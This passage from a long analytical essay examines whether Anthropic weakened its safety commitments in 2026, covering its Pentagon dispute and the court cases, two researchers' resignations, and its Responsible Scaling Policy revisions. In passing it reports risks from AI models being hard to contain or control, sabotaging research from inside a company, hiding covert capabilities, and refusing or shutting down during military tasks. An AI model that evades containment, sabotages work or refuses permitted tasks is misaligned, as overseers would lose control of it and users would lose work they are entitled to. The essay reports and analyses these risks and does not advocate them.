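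Anthropic was refusing for now to supply fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, because Amodei thought current models were too unreliable. He offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, and wrote that it had not accepted. He called partly autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy" and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too.

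The Pentagon denied wanting to do either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who should have the final say. Thayer (2026) later put the government's case well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but an army has to plan around its tools and cannot easily do so if a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

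An operation in January had made officials more worried about this. American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic afterwards asked Palantir whether the forces had used its AI. Michael described this on a podcast that Fortune (2026) covered, and said he was shocked to realise how much the Pentagon relied on Anthropic. The NYU Stern Center noted that nobody had confirmed exactly what the two companies said to each other, and that Claude was then the only large language model the Pentagon could use in classified settings. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

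Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February, the day Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it. On 26 February he announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede".

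### The government's measures and the court rulings

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

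Anthropic sued on 9 March. Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the company had to bring two cases, one in San Francisco and one before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It has mostly won the first and lost the second.

In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked both the designation and Trump's ban on 26 March, as CBS News reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after it had taken two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government had relied on the idea that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the military was using it, but by August nobody disputed that the company had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings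 are hard to inspect. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by seeking to make a public example of a critic. The lawyers Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) noted that the ruling was a final judgment and cancelled the designation under that law.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a conflict. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

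On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. That worry is hard to reconcile with the finding in San Francisco that Anthropic could not enforce its limits technologically, though a model might still refuse a task because of its training. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

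On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending in early December 2026. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of contracts that the surviving designation covers, while Lin's ruling blocks the ban on other agencies and the order against contractors. This division is less hostile than it sounds, since Lin noted in August that the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, then its newest model.

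### Was this commercial drift?

Critics can make a reasonable case from the contracts alone. Anthropic told the public in 2024 that its bans on weapons and malicious hacking would remain, then allowed offensive cyber operations and eventually offered to drop nearly all its other restrictions. By February 2026 it was defending the few that were left. People who had supported Anthropic as a cautious research company might well not have expected it to go so far. Platformer, which was otherwise sympathetic to Anthropic in the dispute, wrote that the company had mostly been "quite enthusiastic about defense work".

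Anthropic's defenders can cite its refusal to sign the Pentagon's clause as evidence that it doesn't lower its standards whenever revenue is at risk. It could have signed, kept the contract and perhaps reasoned that the military had promised not to do the things it feared. Hegseth had said that other suppliers never raised such concerns, and BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* reported that Google and xAI were moving to take on classified work. Anthropic refused while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it later told the courts that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

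A cynic could answer that the refusal was good for business. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, many of whom care about such limits, and employees of rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic. Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War* makes the related argument that Anthropic's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it licence both to pursue its business aggressively and to defy the government. On this view, Anthropic's principles and its ambition both favoured refusing, so the refusal doesn't show which motive decided it.

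This is probably partly true, and Anthropic later had a record stock market listing. But Amodei could not have known that in February, when he had to weigh a specific threat against an uncertain gain in reputation. The threat went far beyond one $200 million agreement, because Hegseth was proposing to cut Anthropic off from every company that worked with the military. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic would accept a large loss to keep at least some of its limits.

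It doesn't cancel the earlier loosening of Anthropic's limits on military use. The company had promised those limits, and it relaxed them between 2024 and 2026. Commercial motives were at most part of the cause. Anthropic believed in arming democracies with AI, and it made its largest concessions under pressure from a government that was also its customer. There is also no sign that military work weakened the tests that the Responsible Scaling Policy required.

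Most of the articles about Sharma appeared before much of this was public. News reports had outlined the disagreement in January and early February, so The Decoder could have mentioned that Anthropic was resisting some of the Pentagon's demands. But the ultimatum came about two weeks after Sharma's letter. It would have been harder on 28 February than on 10 February to cite the defence work as a compromise without mentioning what Anthropic had refused.

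Sharma may have known about the negotiations, since they had been going on for months and concerned the misuse of Claude. His line about constant pressures would fairly describe them. But US defence and intelligence agencies did not start using Claude until 2024, after he had joined, so the Pentagon could have been one source of the pressure he described, but not the original one.

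## How did Anthropic respond?

Anthropic responded to the news of Sharma's resignation with a short statement about his rank that did not discuss the pressures he had described. For years, the company has answered the broader charge that it puts growth before safety by saying that commercial success serves its safety mission.

### The statement to CNN

Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work advancing AI safety research. It also noted that he was not the head of safety or in charge of the company's broader safeguards. CNN paraphrased the statement and reported only these two points, so Anthropic may have said more.

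The correction is accurate. Other people held the responsibilities that some headlines gave Sharma:

- Jan Leike led safety research, according to The American Bazaar.
- Jared Kaplan, a co-founder whom Anthropic had made Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, shared release decisions with Dario Amodei.
- A separate Safeguards organisation ran the protections on live products. CNN did not say who led it.

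Sharma gave no job title in his letter, so Anthropic was correcting journalists rather than him. His rank matters for some purposes, since the leader of one research team would not necessarily know why the company accepted an investor or chose a release date. But anyone who had worked there for two and a half years could have noticed constant pressure.

Anthropic did not tell CNN whether the pressures existed, what had happened to Sharma's two confidential documents, or whether Gulf money and military work had anything to do with his complaint. Its silence on these points is weak evidence for any conclusion, because employers rarely discuss a departing employee's grievances in public and a longer reply would have prolonged the coverage.

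Gizmodo asked Anthropic for comment on the day Sharma left and had no response by the time it published. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune article of 19 February, quoted Sharma's letter and reported that Anthropic had not immediately responded to a request for comment. However, Fortune had run an earlier version of the article in November 2025, so that request may not have been about Sharma. At least one colleague, Ethan Perez, publicly paid tribute to him.

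Anthropic had already conceded part of what Sharma wrote. Nineteen days before his last day, it published a long description of the values it wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that a wiser civilisation would develop AI with more caution and "less commercial pressure", and lists competition and shortages of time and resources among the conditions that shape the company's work. Amodei made similar remarks to Dwarkesh Patel soon after the resignation. Anthropic's leaders therefore seem to agree with Sharma that the pressure is real, but they would dispute that the company gives in to it.

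### Why Anthropic thinks it needs commercial success

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out the company's strategy six months before its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Together with the constitution and Amodei's interviews, it gives an argument with five premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. Important safety research needs the most capable models.
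3. A careful company at the frontier can influence its rivals and the law.
4. Staying at the frontier is very expensive, and customers can pay for it.
5. Anthropic is more careful than the developers who would otherwise take its place.

If all five hold, Anthropic does more good by competing than by staying out. Askell and colleagues called this a "calculated bet" and described commercial success as "central to our mission". On this view, asking whether Anthropic is trading safety for growth is a mistake, because growth funds its safety work.

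Amodei has also suggested that safety is good for sales. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Fortune in January 2026, as Rogelberg reported. But he told Patel a month later that Anthropic's safety work made the commercial pressure harder to bear. Both can be true if customers reward some safety work, such as making a model dependable, but not the rest. The commercial drift that critics suspect would show up in the safety work that customers don't reward.

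### Testing the premises

The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway is probably right, since OpenAI and Google were building it too. But it leaves out that a company trying to lead the field pushes its competitors to move faster, which makes powerful AI arrive sooner. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it might prefer slower progress, and that it must make "every effort" to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing models only once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

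The research premise is stronger. Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in systems near human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that nobody can prove a large model dangerous without having one to study. Sharma's last paper illustrates what a commercial developer can do, because it relied on a very large number of real conversations with a popular chatbot. Still, the argument supports access to very capable models more than it supports selling them or being first. METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 without having built it. And in 2023 Anthropic worried that careful researchers would be stuck with systems "far behind the frontier", but a company in second or third place would not be that far behind.

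Anthropic can point to some influence on competitors and policy. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can build AI responsibly and others have to match it. The company also helped pass SB 53, the California transparency law, and says it argued for a stronger version. In a critical LessWrong post, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) accepted that Anthropic had probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success was extremely useful for influencing policy.

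It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without Anthropic. Dubach pointed out in *Two Anthropics* that rivals' similar safety frameworks do not prove Anthropic's influence, because all the companies faced the same regulatory pressure. CA23 also doubted that being ahead would help Anthropic much. A leading developer could in theory pause and use its lead for safety research, but CA23 expected Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

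Nobody seriously disputes that frontier AI is expensive, but the fourth premise is weak because it sets no upper limit on how much money Anthropic needs. That amount depends on what its rivals spend, so no amount of revenue is ever enough. Amodei told Patel that the company was trying to keep its "10x revenue curve going", and Quiroz-Gutierrez also quoted an earlier remark that a company sitting on the sidelines would "lose and stop existing". Unlike a safety mission that needs only steady funding, one that needs revenue to grow tenfold every year will be under constant pressure, as Sharma said Anthropic's was.

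In its 2026 Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) judged itself against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Revenue is not one of them, which fits the claim that it is only a means. Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". But Anthropic chose the goals and did most of the assessing, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust added closing comments.

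The argument depends heavily on its fifth premise, that Anthropic is better than its rivals. If another leading developer were just as careful, Anthropic would have a much weaker reason to race it. A former employee thinks the company has become a poor judge of whether this premise is true.

### Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He quit around the end of August 2026. In November, he wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) that he had left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

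He believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, and he did not accuse anyone of greed. But he argues that altruism can produce the same compromises. People who think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have a moral reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify giving up a safety principle that would slow it down. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked falling behind.

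The most serious objection to Anthropic's argument is that it could excuse almost any compromise. A particular safeguard usually has a modest and uncertain benefit, while the harm from letting a less careful company win could be enormous and nobody can measure it. The argument will therefore tend to favor dropping a safeguard whenever keeping it could help such a company win. Amodei's argument for taking Gulf money followed this pattern.

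Zarkesh thought the company's strategy had changed in stages. At first it was unsure whether to do research that made models more capable at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without advancing it. Eventually it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable. He gave two examples of safety policies that had yielded to competition:

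- Anthropic removed its commitment to pause alone under certain conditions.
- It reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not keep a business customer's data. Stored data can help a developer spot misuse, which is presumably why he counted this as a safety matter.

Anthropic's own texts partly support this history. In 2023 the company wrote that it generally kept its capabilities research private to avoid speeding up the field. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Amodei was defending as ordinary business the use of Claude to lead 26% of the company's AI development tasks. A company can keep its research private while using AI to do more of it, but the later position shows little of the earlier reluctance to push the frontier.

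Zarkesh also argued that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors. If it trusted them more, it would have less reason to race them, and its employees would have to consider that work they were proud of had done harm. He wrote that he hadn't recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. He now thinks this distrust gets in the way of an agreement to slow AI development. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quoted his warning that it is hard to lead people by example after you have "alienated" them.

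His letter is better evidence about Anthropic than Sharma's in one respect, because he named policies and explained how he thought the pressure worked. But his remark about the high bar is an impression rather than an account of a particular meeting. Some of his views also changed only after he left and talked to people at other companies, who have their own reasons to want Anthropic's critics on their side. He praised OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its models predict text, which could help companies agree on a pace, but admitted that OpenAI may favour that measure because it suits the company.

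Zarkesh's account only partly fits the idea of commercial drift. It supports the claim that competition weakened some of Anthropic's safety policies, but the motive he described is a sincere belief that Anthropic must win for everyone's sake. Investors and customers matter mainly because they fund that effort. His explanation is not a good guide to what Sharma meant in his letter, though, because the two men did different jobs and Sharma never said that he doubted the company's strategy.

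### Has Anthropic set a limit?

In 2023, Anthropic named a point at which it would stop, without which its argument could excuse anything. It wrote that if AI safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and its job would be to sound the alarm. It would act as though this might be the case until it had enough evidence to the contrary. It also planned to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain ability only if they met safety standards. Those commitments became the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's pause commitment was the firmest limit on the argument until Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

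Under the constitution, Claude should put safety ahead of helpfulness when the two conflict, even though helpfulness is what customers pay for. This restricts how Claude behaves, but not how fast Anthropic builds the next model.

The company's sacrifices are more persuasive. Zarkesh credited it with delaying its next large training run, moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The delay is especially good evidence because it risks the frontier position that, according to the argument, Anthropic should protect. But these sacrifices were recent when he wrote, and they do not show how the company behaved while Sharma was there.

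News searches in early December 2026 found no reply from Anthropic to Zarkesh. Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine of the company's actions that seemed to conflict with its mission. Amodei replied that many of them were "consequences of Anthropic's basic theory of change", which the company had held for years. He also listed decisions that he said had hurt the company, including strong biological safeguards, a delay to the Mythos model, the dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these had hurt Anthropic a good deal, but thought that other considerations had forced several of them.

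Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's examples better. One was its comment that "you can't do safety from second place", the least restrained version of the argument for commercial success. Another was a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law and, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's handling of the bill is awkward for Amodei because he told CBS News in 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making these decisions and therefore wanted regulation. Outside rules would be the best answer to Zarkesh's worry about biased judgement, because Anthropic would no longer decide for itself when safety was worth falling behind for.

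## Did Anthropic weaken its safety commitments afterwards?

Fifteen days after Sharma left, Anthropic dropped its most demanding safety promise, to pause if its safeguards were not ready. It kept its existing safeguards and took on new duties to report on risk. The company blamed competition for the change. Over the next nine months it improved its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, but it also let outside evaluators work inside the company and delayed a large training run.

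### The promise and its escape clause

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. A footnote contained an exception, though many people took the commitment to be unconditional.

GovAI traced how the exception grew. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

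Anthropic had thus already made the promise easier to escape sixteen months before dropping it, while Sharma still worked there. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, made a similar point in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, but conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast". GovAI's reviewers noted that Anthropic had not corrected that impression, and that some people trusted its promises less as a result.

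### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved several of its earlier commitments into the second group, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following" those industry recommendations alone.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
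|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic must hold the model back and, if necessary, pause training | No general duty to pause, but a duty to delay in two situations |
| Help for people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Protection at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by governments | A commitment for more dangerous future models | A recommendation to the industry |
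| First threshold for automated AI research | A model can do an entry-level researcher's whole job | A model can fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Left out |

Anthropic weakened its commitments about what it will do when its models become more dangerous, but it did not lower any protection it was already using. As GovAI explained, the old policy started from strong future safeguards that Anthropic could reduce if competitors were careless. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and has to add stronger ones only if its competitors do or it has a clear lead.

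The remaining duties to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the new threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

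These rules don't cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, so Anthropic has no duty to wait in that case. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and has acknowledged that it would often lack the information to be sure.

### What the company promised instead

Anthropic's main replacement for the pause commitment is a Risk Report every three to six months. It goes further than a system card, because Anthropic has to assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. The report also has to cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risk. This closes a gap, because a model can sabotage research or help a thief inside the company before any customer uses it.

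The reports can be long and detailed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims about the danger from misaligned models, including that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also includes a section on the limits of that argument and a review of the argument by Claude.

Version 3.0 also requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar dangers. Under version 2.2, Anthropic only had to tell them before a release. However, version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

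The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic wrote that these were not "hard commitments", but that it would grade its progress publicly and try not to weaken a goal just because it had missed it. It said safety work needs such deadlines because it can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Sharma had written something similar about the company two weeks earlier.

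GovAI's reviewers disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They valued the new reports but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own performance and decides what to remove from the public versions. They thought Anthropic could have added firm commitments with little downside, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

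### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from restraint but anyone who shows it alone loses out. It argued that the danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic stopped while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, which might leave the world less safe than if it had continued.

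Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the same case to TIME. He said it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. He denied that the company had given in to market pressure and presented the change as a practical response to politics and the state of the science.

The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to act in February. The company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and the old escape clause would have covered that situation anyway. GovAI gave a better reason for dropping the promise before it arose. A company that can avoid a pause by invoking an exception has an incentive to play down how much danger its model adds. The old thresholds created a similar incentive, because admitting that a model had crossed one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. GovAI's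 reviewers preferred an open change of policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have embarrassed the company and might have brought in regulators, while a Risk Report admitting serious danger would attract less attention. A pause might also have persuaded governments and competitors that the danger was real. On that view, a company that rules out pausing on its own gives up one of its best ways of solving the collective action problem.

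Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the rewrite was understandable but a bad sign. He thought it showed that Anthropic's methods for assessing and limiting risk were not keeping up with its models. He also worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment when people would raise the alarm.

### Was this commercial drift?

Anthropic lowered a safety standard it had previously promised. The best explanation is competition, which is also the reason the company gave. It is harder to say how much the need for revenue mattered, because a company that pauses loses customers and investors along with its place at the frontier. Kaplan's denial doesn't settle this, since an executive would be unlikely to admit putting sales first.

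Opus 4.6 was already on sale when Anthropic removed the rule, and the company had the ASL-3 safeguards it needed, so the dates do not support the simple explanation that it removed the rule to release a product. The rewrite did free Anthropic from obligations that would have become expensive later, especially security strong enough to resist a government. A changed view of what was achievable probably contributed too, since Karnofsky emphasised the effort behind the existing ASL-3 protections and claimed that the highest standard of security was not currently possible.

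Anthropic was preparing the rewrite during Sharma's last months. The earliest Roadmap goals are dated 19 February, ten days after he left. He may well have known about the plan to drop the pause commitment, and he had a strong interest in how the company held itself to its values. But his letter does not mention the policy, and no public evidence shows that the rewrite influenced his decision to resign.

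### Later versions of the policy

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) made explicit that the company could still pause when the policy did not require it. Under the latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. That is weaker than the old promise, because the company can consider a pause and still decide against it.

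Version 3.2, also from April, was a clearer improvement. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic accepted a check on itself that it could have avoided, so neither commercial nor competitive pressure explains the change well.

In May, Anthropic rewrote the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The earlier wording described AI that could significantly help a skilled team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording covers weapons as damaging as COVID-19 or worse, but the AI must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whose help such a team would otherwise need. The new threshold therefore covers less severe harm but probably requires a more capable model. Anthropic said it better matched the threat the company was worried about, which is plausible since its planned safeguards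 stayed the same.

The July revision reduced transparency inside the company. Anthropic had promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. It cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Better security is a good reason, but fewer people can now check the whole argument. Internal transparency was also one of the subjects Sharma had written about at length. But Anthropic must now disclose every passage it removes from the public version.

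Anthropic has met several of its Roadmap goals. It reported on its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page that it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months ahead of its target date. The system had to match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. The kind of work Sharma's team had set out to do therefore continued after he left.

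Another Roadmap goal required only an internal report on how keeping more user data could improve Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic announced in April that it had finished the report, but the goal did not oblige it to act on it. Zarkesh later accused the company of giving way to competition on subjects including data retention.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's revisions to the automated research threshold mattered most in practice, because the company soon reached that threshold. In version 3.1, Anthropic defined one way of crossing it as a doubling of the pace of AI progress that was plausibly due to AI doing much of the research. If more computing power and better algorithms normally made AI training nine times as effective in a year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9) in the same period. This standard is much harder to meet than doubling each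 researcher's productivity.

In July, Anthropic made the threshold even harder to reach by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. The company reasoned that if AI merely made up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress would not be running out of control. A sceptic could suspect Anthropic of raising the threshold just as its models were getting close to it.

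Four months later, however, Anthropic announced that it had met the new threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November amendment to Anthropic's stock market filing, which said this judgment was "based on what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

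Anthropic had written its old promise for this kind of situation. The new threshold developed from the higher of the two AI research thresholds in version 2.2. If a model had crossed that older threshold, Anthropic would have had to secure it against theft by governments or pause, unless it used the escape clause. The old rule might not have applied yet, because it concerned particular models rather than a company's expectations, but Anthropic was now close to the point where losing the rule would matter.

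### Faster development and outside evaluators

Anthropic called for slower AI progress in 2026 while speeding up its own. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both published papers in favour of a global slowdown. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that they also released flagship models and filed to sell shares within the same two weeks. Competition best explains the releases, and the need for capital explains the filings. Both are consistent with Anthropic's argument, since a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down but refuse to go first. However, a company that only wanted to look responsible would behave in much the same way.

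METR researchers later spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR thought much of the increase came from AI helping with the work. During the same weeks, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow the pace at which they improved their models.

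Anthropic had invited METR in, and METR's findings embarrassed the company shortly before its stock market listing. In September, it went further. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes Amodei's announcement of the arrangement in his essay. The evaluators have access similar to an employee's, which goes well beyond what version 3.0 required. This could help sales by reassuring customers, but a company concerned mainly with its share price would be unlikely to let critics in at that moment. A greater fear of the technology explains the decision better.

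Anthropic also called more actively for regulation. GovAI had complained in March that if the company believed in a collective action problem, it should push harder for laws to solve it. In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Regulation could help a rich company that already does most of what the law would require, though it would bind Anthropic too.

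### What employees feared in November

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies doubted their most powerful internal models could ever be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources. Both companies had models far stronger than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

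The report is good evidence that people who work on the technology had grown more afraid of it. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's standards, because the sources were anonymous and came from two companies. Holding back a powerful model also costs a company sales, so the report does not suggest that Anthropic was releasing whatever it could sell.

Keeping such models for internal use might still serve the company's interests, because a model that speeds up research gives its owner an advantage even if no customer ever uses it. Staff were debating whether to do this with future frontier models. Such a model can also do harm from inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back.

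### The delay and Amodei's proposals

Six days after that report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Amodei was prepared to wait longer. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

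Anthropic thus chose to wait because it had a powerful model coming and was not satisfied with its security, although its competitors had not agreed to wait. This was close to what it had stopped promising to do in February. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay weakens the case that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment because it would never slow down alone. But the old policy would have required Anthropic to wait until its safeguards were ready, whereas now it decides how long to wait.

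Anthropic most likely delayed the release because its view of the danger had changed. It had already reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also described growing criticism from AI safety researchers. Earlier that month, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, so the company may also have hoped to repair its reputation.

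The delay did not hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Amodei could not have counted on that, but the company had raised a record sum less than two weeks earlier and could afford to wait. It is unknown whether Anthropic would also delay if it were short of money.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He still considered a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI would be great. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter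 laws in most areas, an improvement on the draft bill he had admitted handling badly.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported in October that the company was working on a fuller policy about the speed of research. For now, the clearest sign of how far Anthropic will go by itself is the waiting period Amodei described in November. He suggested that the law should make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a voluntary wait of 14 days. The obvious reason for the difference is competition, since a legal limit would slow its rivals too.

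## How much can one resignation show about a company?

A resignation can be strong evidence about a company, but Sharma's is weak evidence that Anthropic lowered its safety standards. He knew the company well and had tried to improve it from inside, but he made no specific accusation against it. Other researchers who left leading AI companies made clearer accusations, and the clearest were about OpenAI.

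### What gives a resignation weight

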